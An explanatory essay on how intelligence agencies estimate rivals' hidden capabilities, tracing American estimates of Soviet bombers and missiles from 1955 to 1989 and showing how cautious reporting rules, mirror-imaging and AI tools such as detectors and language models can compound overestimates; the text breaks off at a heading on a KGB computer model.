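# How AI-assisted estimates of rivals' hidden capabilities could fail or inflame arms races

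## How hidden capabilities are estimated and why caution biases the result

Governments keep some weapons secret, and their rivals try to find out what they are hiding. During the Cold War the United States spent heavily on counting Soviet bombers, missiles and warheads that it could not inspect, and the Soviet Union studied American strength in the same way. A hidden capability is any weapon, force, programme or AI model that a state or company conceals or is suspected of having. This includes AI models that a laboratory uses internally and has not released.

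Intelligence agencies estimate hidden capabilities because outsiders cannot count them. An estimate is a judgment about something not directly observed, ideally with a stated range and probability. The best-known American form is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), in which the US intelligence agencies give an agreed judgment on a question and note any dissents. Governments set budgets and negotiate treaties based on such judgments, so errors in either direction matter. Overestimating a rival's capabilities can prompt a build-up, to which the rival then responds with its own. Underestimating them leaves a state open to surprise, and perhaps to a hurried build-up once it discovers the error.

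AI now does part of the work of estimating hidden capabilities, but whoever reports an estimate still usually fears erring in one direction, too high or too low, more than the other.

### From fragments to a number

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, imagined an officer giving a briefing on aerial reconnaissance photographs in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*. The officer reports a new airfield at a certain location, with a longest runway of 10,000 feet. He then says it is almost certainly a military airfield. Finally, he says the country could easily lengthen the runways and use the airfield as a staging base for its strategic forces, and that sooner or later it probably will.

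The officer can state the runway's length as fact because the camera recorded it. The officer's conclusion that the field is military is a judgment based on circumstantial evidence, such as the military aircraft parked there, and Kent reckoned that such evidence makes the case about 90 percent of the way. The remark about longer runways has almost no evidence behind it. The rival government may not have decided whether to lengthen them, in which case nobody knows the answer. Kent observed that the most important passages in intelligence writing are mostly judgments, because states guard most closely what others most want to know.

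An estimate of numbers has the same layers. Suppose analysts want to know the size of a missile force. They have photographs of one assembly hall, radar tracks of a few test flights and a defector's account of a training school. To get a count from these, they must assume how many shifts the hall works, whether there are other halls, and how many of the finished missiles go to military units. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, so the analysts should give a range, such as even odds that the rival has more than 50 missiles and one chance in ten that it has more than 200. Planners will then ask how large the force will be in five years, and the analysts must add guesses about budgets, engineering trouble and what the rival's leaders want. Smith (1969), writing from inside the CIA's estimating staff in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, called the projection of numbers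 "the most precarious of all estimative exercises", especially more than two or three years ahead.

Early Cold War estimates often blurred the distinctions between what a rival has, what it could have later and what it intends to do with it. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American agencies wrote one series of papers between 1946 and 1952 on whether the Soviet Union intended to start a war, and a parallel series on what its forces could do if it did. The papers on capabilities described worst cases, usually eighteen months to two years in the future, and left aside how likely war was. The projected date of danger kept moving later. It was January 1952 before the agencies agreed, with some caution, that a deliberate Soviet decision to start a global war that year was unlikely. It is proper to work out what an enemy could do in wartime, but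 a reader who sees only the estimate of capabilities may well conclude that the enemy is planning a war.

Assumptions do the most damage when analysts do not notice them. Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks, plans or builds as one's own side would. British experts made this mistake during the Second World War when they studied the German V-2. The V-2 ran on liquid fuel, but their leading rocket specialist knew solid-fuel rockets, judged correctly that a solid-fuel rocket of that size was impractical, and concluded that the object on the German test stands could not be a rocket.

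A single habit of this kind can lead analysts to overestimate some forces and underestimate others. American estimators cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, and they assumed that Soviet planners did too. In 1954 they therefore expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to refuel its bombers on the way to America. Garthoff puts the number it acquired at about 70. In 1960 they thought it would want about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could strike only Europe and Asia, but that force reached 709. Garthoff attributes both errors largely to American analysts projecting their own priorities onto Soviet leaders, who faced NATO's nuclear forces nearby and did not regard Europe as peripheral.

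### Four places where a machine can enter

Image-recognition software can search satellite pictures for silos, launchers or runways over far more ground than analysts could cover by eye. But when few of the places searched contain the target (a low base rate), most of the sites it flags can be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100,000 candidate sites hold missiles. A detector that finds 95 percent of the real sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 19 real sites and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged sites hold missiles. Someone who knows only that the software is right 99 times in 100 will badly overcount the missile sites.

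Software can also combine sources, weighing images against intercepted messages, customs records and agents' reports. This can mislead when several reports come from the same origin. Suppose an analyst gives a secret programme one chance in ten, and each of five reports is three times as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it does not. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 96 percent. If all five repeat the same rumour, it should rise only to 25 percent. Software that cannot trace where the reports came from cannot distinguish these cases.

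Mirror-imaging can also enter through forecasting. A model projects today's estimated force forward using relations its designers chose, such as how fast factories expand, how a government divides its budget, and how soon a laboratory catches up with a leader. The designers may set these values by assuming that the rival behaves as their own country would. Readers of the forecast are unlikely to see that assumption, because it is stored as a number in a settings file.

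The last step is to put the judgment into words, which a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can now do in draft. Kent's experience suggests that much can go wrong at this step even when the analysis is sound. In March 1951 the agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A senior State Department reader took this to mean odds far lower than the 65 to 35 in favor that Kent had in mind. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed fixed meanings for such terms, with "probable" standing for about 75 percent, give or take 12 points, but met years of indifference and resistance. Language models learn from text in which people use these words just as loosely.

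### Why the prudent figure is a high one

An analyst who has worked through all this may still have to report a single number, q. Let F(x) be the probability the analyst assigns to the rival having x missiles or fewer. Suppose each missile by which q falls short of the truth does harm Cu (u for underestimate), and each missile by which it exceeds the truth does harm Co (o for overestimate).

Consider raising q by one. With probability 1 − F(q) the rival has more than q missiles, and the change saves Cu. With probability F(q) the rival has no more than q, and the change adds Co. It pays to keep raising q as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected addition, and to stop where they balance:

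Cu × (1 − F(q)) = Co × F(q), which gives F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

Economists call this the newsvendor rule, after the problem of how many papers to stock when unsold copies are worthless and every missing copy is a lost sale. In an example from *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, lecture notes from the University of Athens, each unit short costs 6 and each unit left over costs 2. The shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs is 6/(6+2), or 0.75. If demand is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, the seller should stock 3, the smallest quantity that covers demand at least three-quarters of the time, even though average demand is only 2.

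In the missile example, the analyst's median belief is 50 and the 90th percentile is 200. If the analyst's superiors regard an underestimate as nine times as bad as an overestimate, the rule gives a ratio of 9/(9+1), or 0.9, so the figure that minimises expected loss is the 90th percentile, 200. Other weights give other figures. The table below assumes that the analyst's beliefs form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is common when an estimate could be off by a factor of several.

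| Cost of one missile too few against one too many | Cu / (Cu + Co) | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.10 | about 12 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | about 104 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 200 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | about 620 |

Every row uses the same evidence about the rival. The figures differ by a factor of fifty because the reporters fear different errors. The top row deserves as much attention as the bottom one, because an office that has recently raised a false alarm, or a government that would rather not pay for a response, may worry more about overestimating than underestimating and report 12.

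American estimators in the Cold War mostly belonged in the lower rows. Garthoff writes that they judged what was most likely and also, or sometimes instead, the worst case, and that they hedged towards the worst case that seemed plausible. They thought an underestimate could end in disaster and defeat, whereas an overestimate would "only bring over insurance". According to Garthoff, nobody ever directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the likeliest threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to elected leaders and their appointees, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by shading the estimate. Worst-case assumptions of this sort contributed to the "missile gap", the belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

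Agencies with no rival behave in much the same way. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote in *The Perils of Prudence* that if one set of assumptions implied one cancer case per 100,000 people and another implied one per 10,000, most American agencies that regulate health risks would adopt the higher figure, even if it were much less likely to be accurate.

### How a safe number becomes a wrong belief

The arithmetic that leads to 200 is correct. With the beliefs in the table and a nine-to-one ratio of losses, reporting 50 has an expected loss of about 482, in units of Co, while reporting 200 has an expected loss of about 288. Someone who must report a single figure and bear those losses should choose 200.

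The mistake comes when the figure is passed on without its explanation. The analyst believes there is a nine-in-ten chance that the rival has fewer than 200 missiles, and would put the average at about 90. A minister who reads only that the rival has 200 takes this for the likely number. Warnings in the text may not help much. Smith complained that senior readers pay little attention to qualifications, and that they denounce the whole estimate as wrong if something it called "probable" doesn't happen.

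*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast depends on how errors are penalized and need not be the average. In a contest to forecast a volatile price, a statistician who knew exactly how the price arose forecast its true average for each day, while an optimist always said 5 and a pessimist always said 0.05. Over 100,000 rounds, the statistician won easily when the penalty was the squared error. The pessimist came out slightly ahead under the absolute error, and the optimist won when the error was measured as a share of the forecast, though neither had any skill. If asked only for a "best prediction," one forecaster may therefore give an average and another a high percentile. Gneiting recommends either announcing the penalty in advance or asking for a named quantity, such as the mean or the 90th percentile. For the missile force, that would mean reporting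 a median of 50 with a one-in-ten chance of more than 200, and letting the minister decide how much to guard against the higher number.

Without such labels, safety margins compound. Suppose the analyst reports 200 missiles, and the next office mistakes that figure for a median, multiplies it by the same safety margin of four and reports 800. The original evidence implies about a one in two hundred chance that the rival has more than 800. A third office doing the same would report 3,200.

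Cautious assumptions can also compound within a single calculation. Suppose an analyst estimates a missile force by multiplying the number of factories, the output of each, and the share of missiles that reach military units. If the analyst uses the 90th percentile for all three, the result is well above the 90th percentile for the force as a whole. When the three quantities are independent and about equally uncertain, the chance that the true number exceeds the estimate is roughly one in 75.

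AI systems create more places where safety margins can go unnoticed. Under the same rule for weighing errors, if missing a launcher is nine times as bad as a false alarm, detection software should flag any object with more than a 10 percent chance of being one. That threshold is sensible for choosing what an analyst should look at but terrible for counting launchers, because about nine in ten of the objects that barely clear it are something else. If a forecasting program then counts every flagged object as a launcher, and an official has told a language model to stress the gravest reading of the forecast, the final text contains several safety margins whose combined size no one person chose or could easily work out.

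### When leaning high is right, and what it can cost

Worst-case analysis means planning or reporting based on the most dangerous plausible reading of the evidence instead of the most likely one. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, defended it in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco (McNamara, 1967), saying that planners must be "conservative" about both the capabilities and the intentions of a potential attacker. He was explaining how large a nuclear force the United States needed to survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. If that force proved too small, there might be no second chance, whereas surplus missiles would only cost money. When surprise is ruinous and overbuilding is cheap, the formula itself gives a high figure.

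McNamara also distinguished the case he planned for from the one he thought likely. He sized American forces for the worst plausible case, but said in the same speech that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States in a first strike and that he believed it was not seriously trying to acquire that ability.

The wartime atomic bomb is a harder example because the estimate behind it was wrong, yet acting on it was reasonable. American scientists urged the project forward because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in June 1942 against a crash programme. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, criticises several such sprints but defends this one as the right choice given what the scientists knew in 1942. They had little intelligence about the German effort and good reason to dread coming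 second. The article also notes that the project took vast resources from other war production, brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and produced secrets that the Soviet Union stole and used to build its own bomb faster.

The weakness in the insurance argument is that a state that arms against an exaggerated threat may well make the threat grow, whereas a homeowner who overinsures does not make a fire more likely. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), a transcript of the San Francisco speech, includes his warning of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" in which a heavy missile defence across the United States would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel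 it out.

In the formula, Co then covers much more than the price of surplus missiles, because it must include whatever the rival builds in reply and the further spending that this provokes at home. Allowing for a reply also undermines F, because the derivation assumes that the report cannot affect the rival's force. Garthoff finds the same flaw in the American estimates. With rare exceptions, the analysts who wrote them took Soviet intentions and programmes as given, and did not recognise that these were partly reactions to American policy, including policy based on the estimates themselves.

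Overestimates may do even more harm with AI, because a rival can deliberately encourage them. The *Bulletin* article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake and that doing so could lead other countries to spend heavily on trying to match something unachievable. With missiles, a state that arms itself against a force that does not exist may eventually face a real one. Its analysts will then find that the rival has about as many missiles as they once reported, and they may conclude that their original estimate was right.

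## American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955 to 1989

American intelligence agencies regularly estimated Soviet bomber and missile forces from the mid-1950s until the Soviet Union broke up. Many of the estimates are now public, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built. The agencies expected far too many bombers in 1955 and far too many long-range missiles from 1957 to 1961. They expected far too few missiles between 1963 and 1968, and from the mid-1970s their forecasts were again too high.

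### Bombers: a factory floor and an assumed plan of attack

On 13 July 1955 American air attachés in Moscow watched the Aviation Day parade and counted twenty-eight Bison jet bombers flying over in groups of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence officers reasoned that the Soviet Union had probably built about twice as many as it could put in the air at once. From 1955 to 1957 American intelligence agencies projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

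The parade seemed to confirm a calculation based on other evidence, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. All the Bisons came from one factory, at Fili in Moscow. Air Force analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime aerial photographs, and attachés reported any new annexe they could see from outside. The analysts then used the floor space to estimate how many aircraft an efficient plant could build. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that output would climb along the "learning curve" American manufacturers had found in their own plants, and that a second factory would open once the first had reached its peak. The result was roughly 500 bombers by the early 1960s.

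In targeting studies, American analysts had also concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to destroy its presumed targets. The two figures agreed, which made each seem more reliable, although nobody had seen a second factory or a plan of attack.

Economists at the CIA, led by a young analyst named Edward Proctor, found the mistake. They had no mandate to study weapons, but they estimated what the Soviet Union spent on them, and they knew how Soviet factories numbered their goods. In the attachés' photographs, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture. The aircraft ending in 24 and 31 were built about as far apart in time as those ending in 22 and 24, which was too little time to build six more in between. The factory was therefore building in batches of five,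 not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied, with some reason, that the sample was too small to outweigh its other evidence. Photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped the CIA's case, and by 1958 the "bomber gap" had disappeared.

Analysts kept their assumption about what the Soviet Union wanted after the bomber forecast failed. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence just changed "bombers" to "missiles" and kept the number 500. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file built around a review that the CIA officer Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968, gives a kinder account, which attributes much of the missile forecast to the shock of the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, and to Nikita Khrushchev's boasts. But Stoertz also lists the Soviet cutback in bombers as an influence, because the estimators presumed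 that the Soviet Union had cut back on bombers in favour of missiles. On either account, the failure of the bomber forecast gave analysts a reason to believe the missile forecast.

### Missiles: from 500 to four

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and no defence could stop it. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union might have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The United States planned to have about 65 of its own by 1961, and this projected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap". The table shows how the estimates later fell. Its final row comes from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint.

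| Estimate issued | Whose figure | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agreed | up to 500 | none given |
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | CIA director | 50–100 | 150–300 |
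| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

Analysts again based much of the estimate on production capacity. The range in the February 1960 estimate ran from the output of one factory to the output of two. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an annex to the June 1961 estimate, shows the calculation. One large plant could reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month after about eighteen months, so by mid-1961 it could have made 200 to 300, less those fired in tests. Analysts thought the plant was probably in Kuybyshev but could not identify it. They were estimating what a well-run factory could produce if the Soviet government ordered maximum output.

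American analysts also used assumptions about Soviet military requirements to estimate Soviet missile forces. For the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they calculated how many missiles a first salvo would need to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the American nuclear bombers. The answers varied so much with the inputs that the agencies rejected them as a reliable guide to Soviet goals. Instead, they sketched three illustrative Soviet programmes, and each agency picked the one it believed. By one count, the estimate contained thirty-six dissenting footnotes.

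In a February 1961 briefing note in the CIA file, Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. But the missile was so important to American security, he wrote, that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers."

Tests offered the best direct evidence, because radar stations and other sensors outside the Soviet Union could detect nearly every successful launch. The Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs by August 1958, and a long pause followed. Air Force analysts thought the missile worked and was already being deployed, while CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the design was in trouble. Garthoff reports that by 1961 the agencies recognised that the pause reflected unresolved problems.

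Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, argued that the CIA's staff were misleading their own director. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before anyone could rely on it, so Lanphier reasoned that if the Soviet Union was about to deploy 100 missiles, it must have held more than six tests. He told Senator Stuart Symington, and the two men took the argument to Allen Dulles, the CIA director. An interagency committee looked for the extra tests and found none. Lanphier's rule was sensible, but the small number of tests could equally have meant that the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that it was.

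The estimators changed their view slowly because they refused, Stoertz writes, to treat the absence of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that there was no deployment. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He turned out to be right about the missiles, but who had the better argument at the time depends on how much of the Soviet Union anyone had looked at.

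### What the satellites changed

In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM sites in the Soviet Union. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, and the overflights ended. In August the secret Corona satellite programme recovered its first film, which held more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less detailed than the U-2's but covered far more ground.

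How much area the photographs covered mattered more than how sharp they were, because analysts had to show that launch complexes were absent. If the Soviet Union had scattered 20 complexes at random over the likely regions, photographs of a tenth of those regions would have missed all 20 about 12 percent of the time, so finding none would have proved little. With half the regions photographed, the chance of missing all 20 would have fallen to about one in a million.

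By September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to hold missile sites. They knew what to look for because deployed sites closely resembled launch pads that U-2s had photographed at the test ranges. Many of the suspected areas turned out to be empty. The analysts listed five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places that nobody had suspected. That spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had told his handlers that Khrushchev's missile force was practically nonexistent.

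The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, issued in September 1961, put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies now believed the number was low because Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for a smaller successor. The Soviet Union actually had four launchers, all at one complex.

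The same document forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count of 91 falls inside that range. For the high figure, the analysts started from 25 launchers and added eight for each of twelve complexes, eight under construction and four about to begin, for a total of 121. For the low figure, they started from 10 and added eight for each of only eight complexes, for a total of 74. A site took about eighteen months or more to build, so most of what could be ready by mid-1963 was already under construction or about to start. They declined to forecast further ahead. They also had some luck, since Soviet deployment stalled for technical reasons in the summer and autumn of 1962 and the total still fell within their range.

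Even then, the Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and 250 for mid-1963. According to Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird, SAC's intelligence staff had given briefings claiming that the missing missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. An analyst who believes this can explain away any photograph that shows no missiles, so more photographs will not change his mind.

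Satellite pictures mostly confirmed the agencies' estimates of the Soviet medium-range missile force. In September 1961 the agencies put it at 250 to 300 launchers, about the same as in June, and the new pictures firmly identified some 50 fixed sites with about 200 pads in the western Soviet Union alone. But the agencies greatly underestimated the force's growth, expecting it to level off at 350 to 450 launchers when it eventually reached 709.

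British intelligence had much the same evidence as American intelligence but drew different conclusions. Its estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than the American ones, but its estimates of medium-range missiles were relatively poor for most of the period. Because the evidence was so similar, most of the difference must have come from the assumptions each country's analysts made.

### The American build-up outlasted the gap

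After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because he had sent a general to find out what had happened to the bomber gap and had learned how many assumptions lay behind it. Many of his critics in Congress did not know that history, or that the U-2 existed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and early in 1961 his administration accelerated the programmes for the Minuteman missile, based in hardened silos, and the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

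The missile gap disappeared from American estimates in September 1961, but the United States kept building missiles. It added 1,060 strategic missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, by Garthoff's count, and ended with 1,000 Minutemen and 54 of the larger Titans. McNamara, who presided over this build-up, explained in his San Francisco speech that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and he could not be sure that it wouldn't. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

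That is strong testimony that uncertainty about the Soviet Union enlarged the American force, though we cannot tell from it by how much. American planners had other reasons to want missiles in silos and submarines, chiefly that bombers on open airfields were vulnerable to even a modest attack. Garthoff himself thinks the United States did not generally tailor its forces to match or counter Soviet ones.

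The United States stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967 but then began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. By 1980 it had 9,200 strategic warheads, while the Soviet Union had 6,000.

### The underestimates of 1963 to 1968

Once the agencies had learned to count Soviet missiles, their estimates of current strength were accurate, and their forecasts for the next two years were usually good. Garthoff's figures show that their longer-range forecasts were too low, and that the shortfall grew the further ahead they looked.

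| Forecast made in | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The figure of 1,601 might have been higher still without the arms agreement of 1972, which froze construction of new launchers.

The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in numbers, or to build a force that could disarm it in a single strike. The intelligence agencies thought that Soviet leaders wanted an effective deterrent, and that a few hundred protected missiles would be enough. Space projects, missile defences and Khrushchev's plans for the civilian economy would, they thought, compete for the money. They therefore expected the Soviet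 missile force to grow at "a moderate pace".

Each of these points was plausible, but the United States also said it wanted only to deter while it was building toward more than 1,000 ICBMs. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the estimators did not expect the Soviet Union to want a similar surplus, if only to show it was an equal. They assumed until 1969 that the Soviet Union would settle for less.

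Albert Wohlstetter made these errors famous. As an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, he had warned in 1959 that SAC's bases were dangerously exposed to attack. In 1974 he published articles in *Foreign Policy* that compared American defence secretaries' forecasts since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts had mostly been too low. Wohlstetter used this to attack the common belief that the United States habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built up its own forces in response.

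He was right about the forecasts of the 1960s, as the table above shows, but his starting date excluded the missile gap, the largest overestimate in the series. By the time his articles appeared, the errors were also shifting from underestimates to overestimates. According to a CIA review that Garthoff cites, every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

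### Team B and the second wave of overestimates

Soviet missile numbers had by then passed the American total, and critics of arms control thought the agencies complacent. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let a panel of outsiders see the same secret data as the official estimators and write a rival estimate. The panel, known as Team B, was led by the historian Richard Pipes, and its members held notably hard-line views. They concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that it might well expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly.

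Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It greatly overestimated the Backfire's range, and it also overestimated the accuracy of the two newest large Soviet ICBMs. It expected a mobile missile defence system, which never appeared. It warned that the Soviet Union might convert its SS-20 missiles, which could reach Europe, into ICBMs, but this never happened. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

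Team B reasoned about submarine detection as the Air Force had reasoned in 1960. American agencies had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines other than by sound. Team B considered this lack of evidence ominous, but the threat never materialised.

Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Not everyone who discussed his paper judged Team B so harshly. Steven Rosen of Harvard accepted that some of the projections were mistaken, but thought the exercise had usefully forced analysts to face the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently from Americans. Richard Betts of Columbia was troubled that the two teams never fully debated their differences, because a debate might have exposed their hidden assumptions. Team B had the same evidence as the official team, but its members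 already leaned one way, so it is hard to tell from its conclusions how far the evidence alone supported them.

Its direct effect on the official estimates, which were already rising, was small. After Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, the agencies decided that Soviet missiles were more accurate than they had thought. They calculated that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos by 1980 or 1981, and politicians began to speak of a "window of vulnerability". A reassessment in 1983 lowered the accuracy estimate, and the next full estimate moved the date to the early 1990s.

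In 1976 the CIA also roughly doubled its estimate of the share of national output that the Soviet Union spent on defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It had found that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had assumed, so the forces it already knew about cost more to produce. It had not found any extra tanks or missiles. The new figure was evidence of a heavier burden on the Soviet economy, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence of a bigger army.

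From 1976 to 1983 the agencies also put the growth of Soviet defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts calculated that it had been about 2 percent since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. Over seven years, spending grows by 36 percent at 4.5 percent a year, but by 15 percent at 2 percent a year. Team B had described a relentless build-up, free of economic limits, just as Soviet leaders were slowing it down. After the CIA gave Congress the new figures in 1983, Reagan administration spokesmen stopped mentioning the "spending gap", which the administration had been using to win support for a larger defence budget.

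### What the CIA found when it checked its own forecasts

In April 1989 the CIA's analysts finished a review of their past estimates of Soviet intercontinental forces. The agencies had predicted dates of entry into service that were too early for 10 of 17 new or modernised weapons and too late for only one. From 1978 to 1985 even the low end of their estimated range for Soviet warheads was above the real number. In 1972 they forecast a new heavy bomber for 1978, then repeatedly pushed the date back, and the aircraft appeared in 1988.

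The analysts had spotted part of the cause in 1982. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable, but together the forecasts added up to a force that the Soviet Union could have bought only with a huge rise in spending. If a country has ten weapons under development, each with an independent 70 percent chance of going ahead on schedule, an analyst who considers them one at a time may reasonably include all ten. But the expected total is seven, and the chance that all ten go ahead on schedule is less than 3 percent.

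By 1986 the CIA had a computer method that addressed the overestimates of Soviet forces. It ran thousands of simulations, varying the uncertain quantities for each weapon at random, and produced a forecast for the whole force. The method could not identify which programmes the Soviet Union would cut, but it could reduce the projected total to a believable level. Douglas MacEachin, who headed Soviet analysis at the CIA, proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's National Intelligence Estimate, but the proposal failed and the overestimates continued.

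The estimators were also slow to see that the Cold War was ending. In December 1988 they wrote that they had found no convincing evidence of basic change in the Soviet approach to nuclear war, and they forecast 80 to 120 new Blackjack bombers by the late 1990s. Within a week Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In June 1988, CIA analysts outside the joint process had suggested there was a good chance of unilateral cuts. By August 1991 the Blackjack forecast had fallen to about 40.

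### Did budgets or past mistakes drive the errors?

The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet threat because it wanted bombers and missiles of its own. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, stood to gain from a low one. From 1959 to 1961, the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles were higher than the Army's and the Navy's. All three services had the same evidence, so the difference is unlikely to be a coincidence.

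The agencies' interests are a weaker explanation for the error they all shared. In February 1960 the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 185, within the range most other agencies accepted, but the actual number was four. The State Department did not buy missiles, yet it leaned higher than the CIA in August 1960 and again in June 1961. In August 1960 even the Army and Navy forecast more than twice as many launchers for mid-1963 as the Soviet Union turned out to have. Low figures did not always reflect good judgment either. Kaplan reports that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. In 1964, when the Air Force still stood to gain from a high estimate, its dissenting forecast for 1970 was 600 to 900 launchers, far below the actual 1,371.

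Overcorrection is the other common explanation, and it fits some of the swings. The low forecasts of the 1960s followed a notorious false alarm, and Garthoff believes they heightened the alarm of the 1970s. He also suggests that the agencies overstated Soviet missile accuracy in the late 1970s partly because they had understated it before. But the agencies overestimated missiles right after overestimating bombers, when overcorrection should have lowered the figure. And the overestimates that began in 1974 lasted at least twelve years, even though analysts had to lower their earlier figures every year because they proved too high.

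The errors match analysts' assumptions about the purpose of the Soviet force more closely than either explanation. In the 1950s, analysts believed the Soviet Union meant to destroy American forces on the ground, and they estimated 500 bombers and then 500 missiles. In the 1960s, they believed it wanted a modest deterrent and estimated a few hundred. Dissenters in the 1970s believed it wanted to win a nuclear war and expected more of nearly everything. Satellites gave the agencies a reliable count of what already existed, but the longer forecasts still depended on these beliefs. In October 1963, analysts could identify about 220 ICBM launchers, finished or under construction, but they had to guess how many launchers Soviet leaders would order by 1969.

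## The KGB computer model of American strength

From 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, used a computer model to try to calculate how dangerous the United States had become. The model reduced the strength of the two countries to a single number. The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released the study in 2015 but blacked out many of the passages about its sources.

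### One number for two countries

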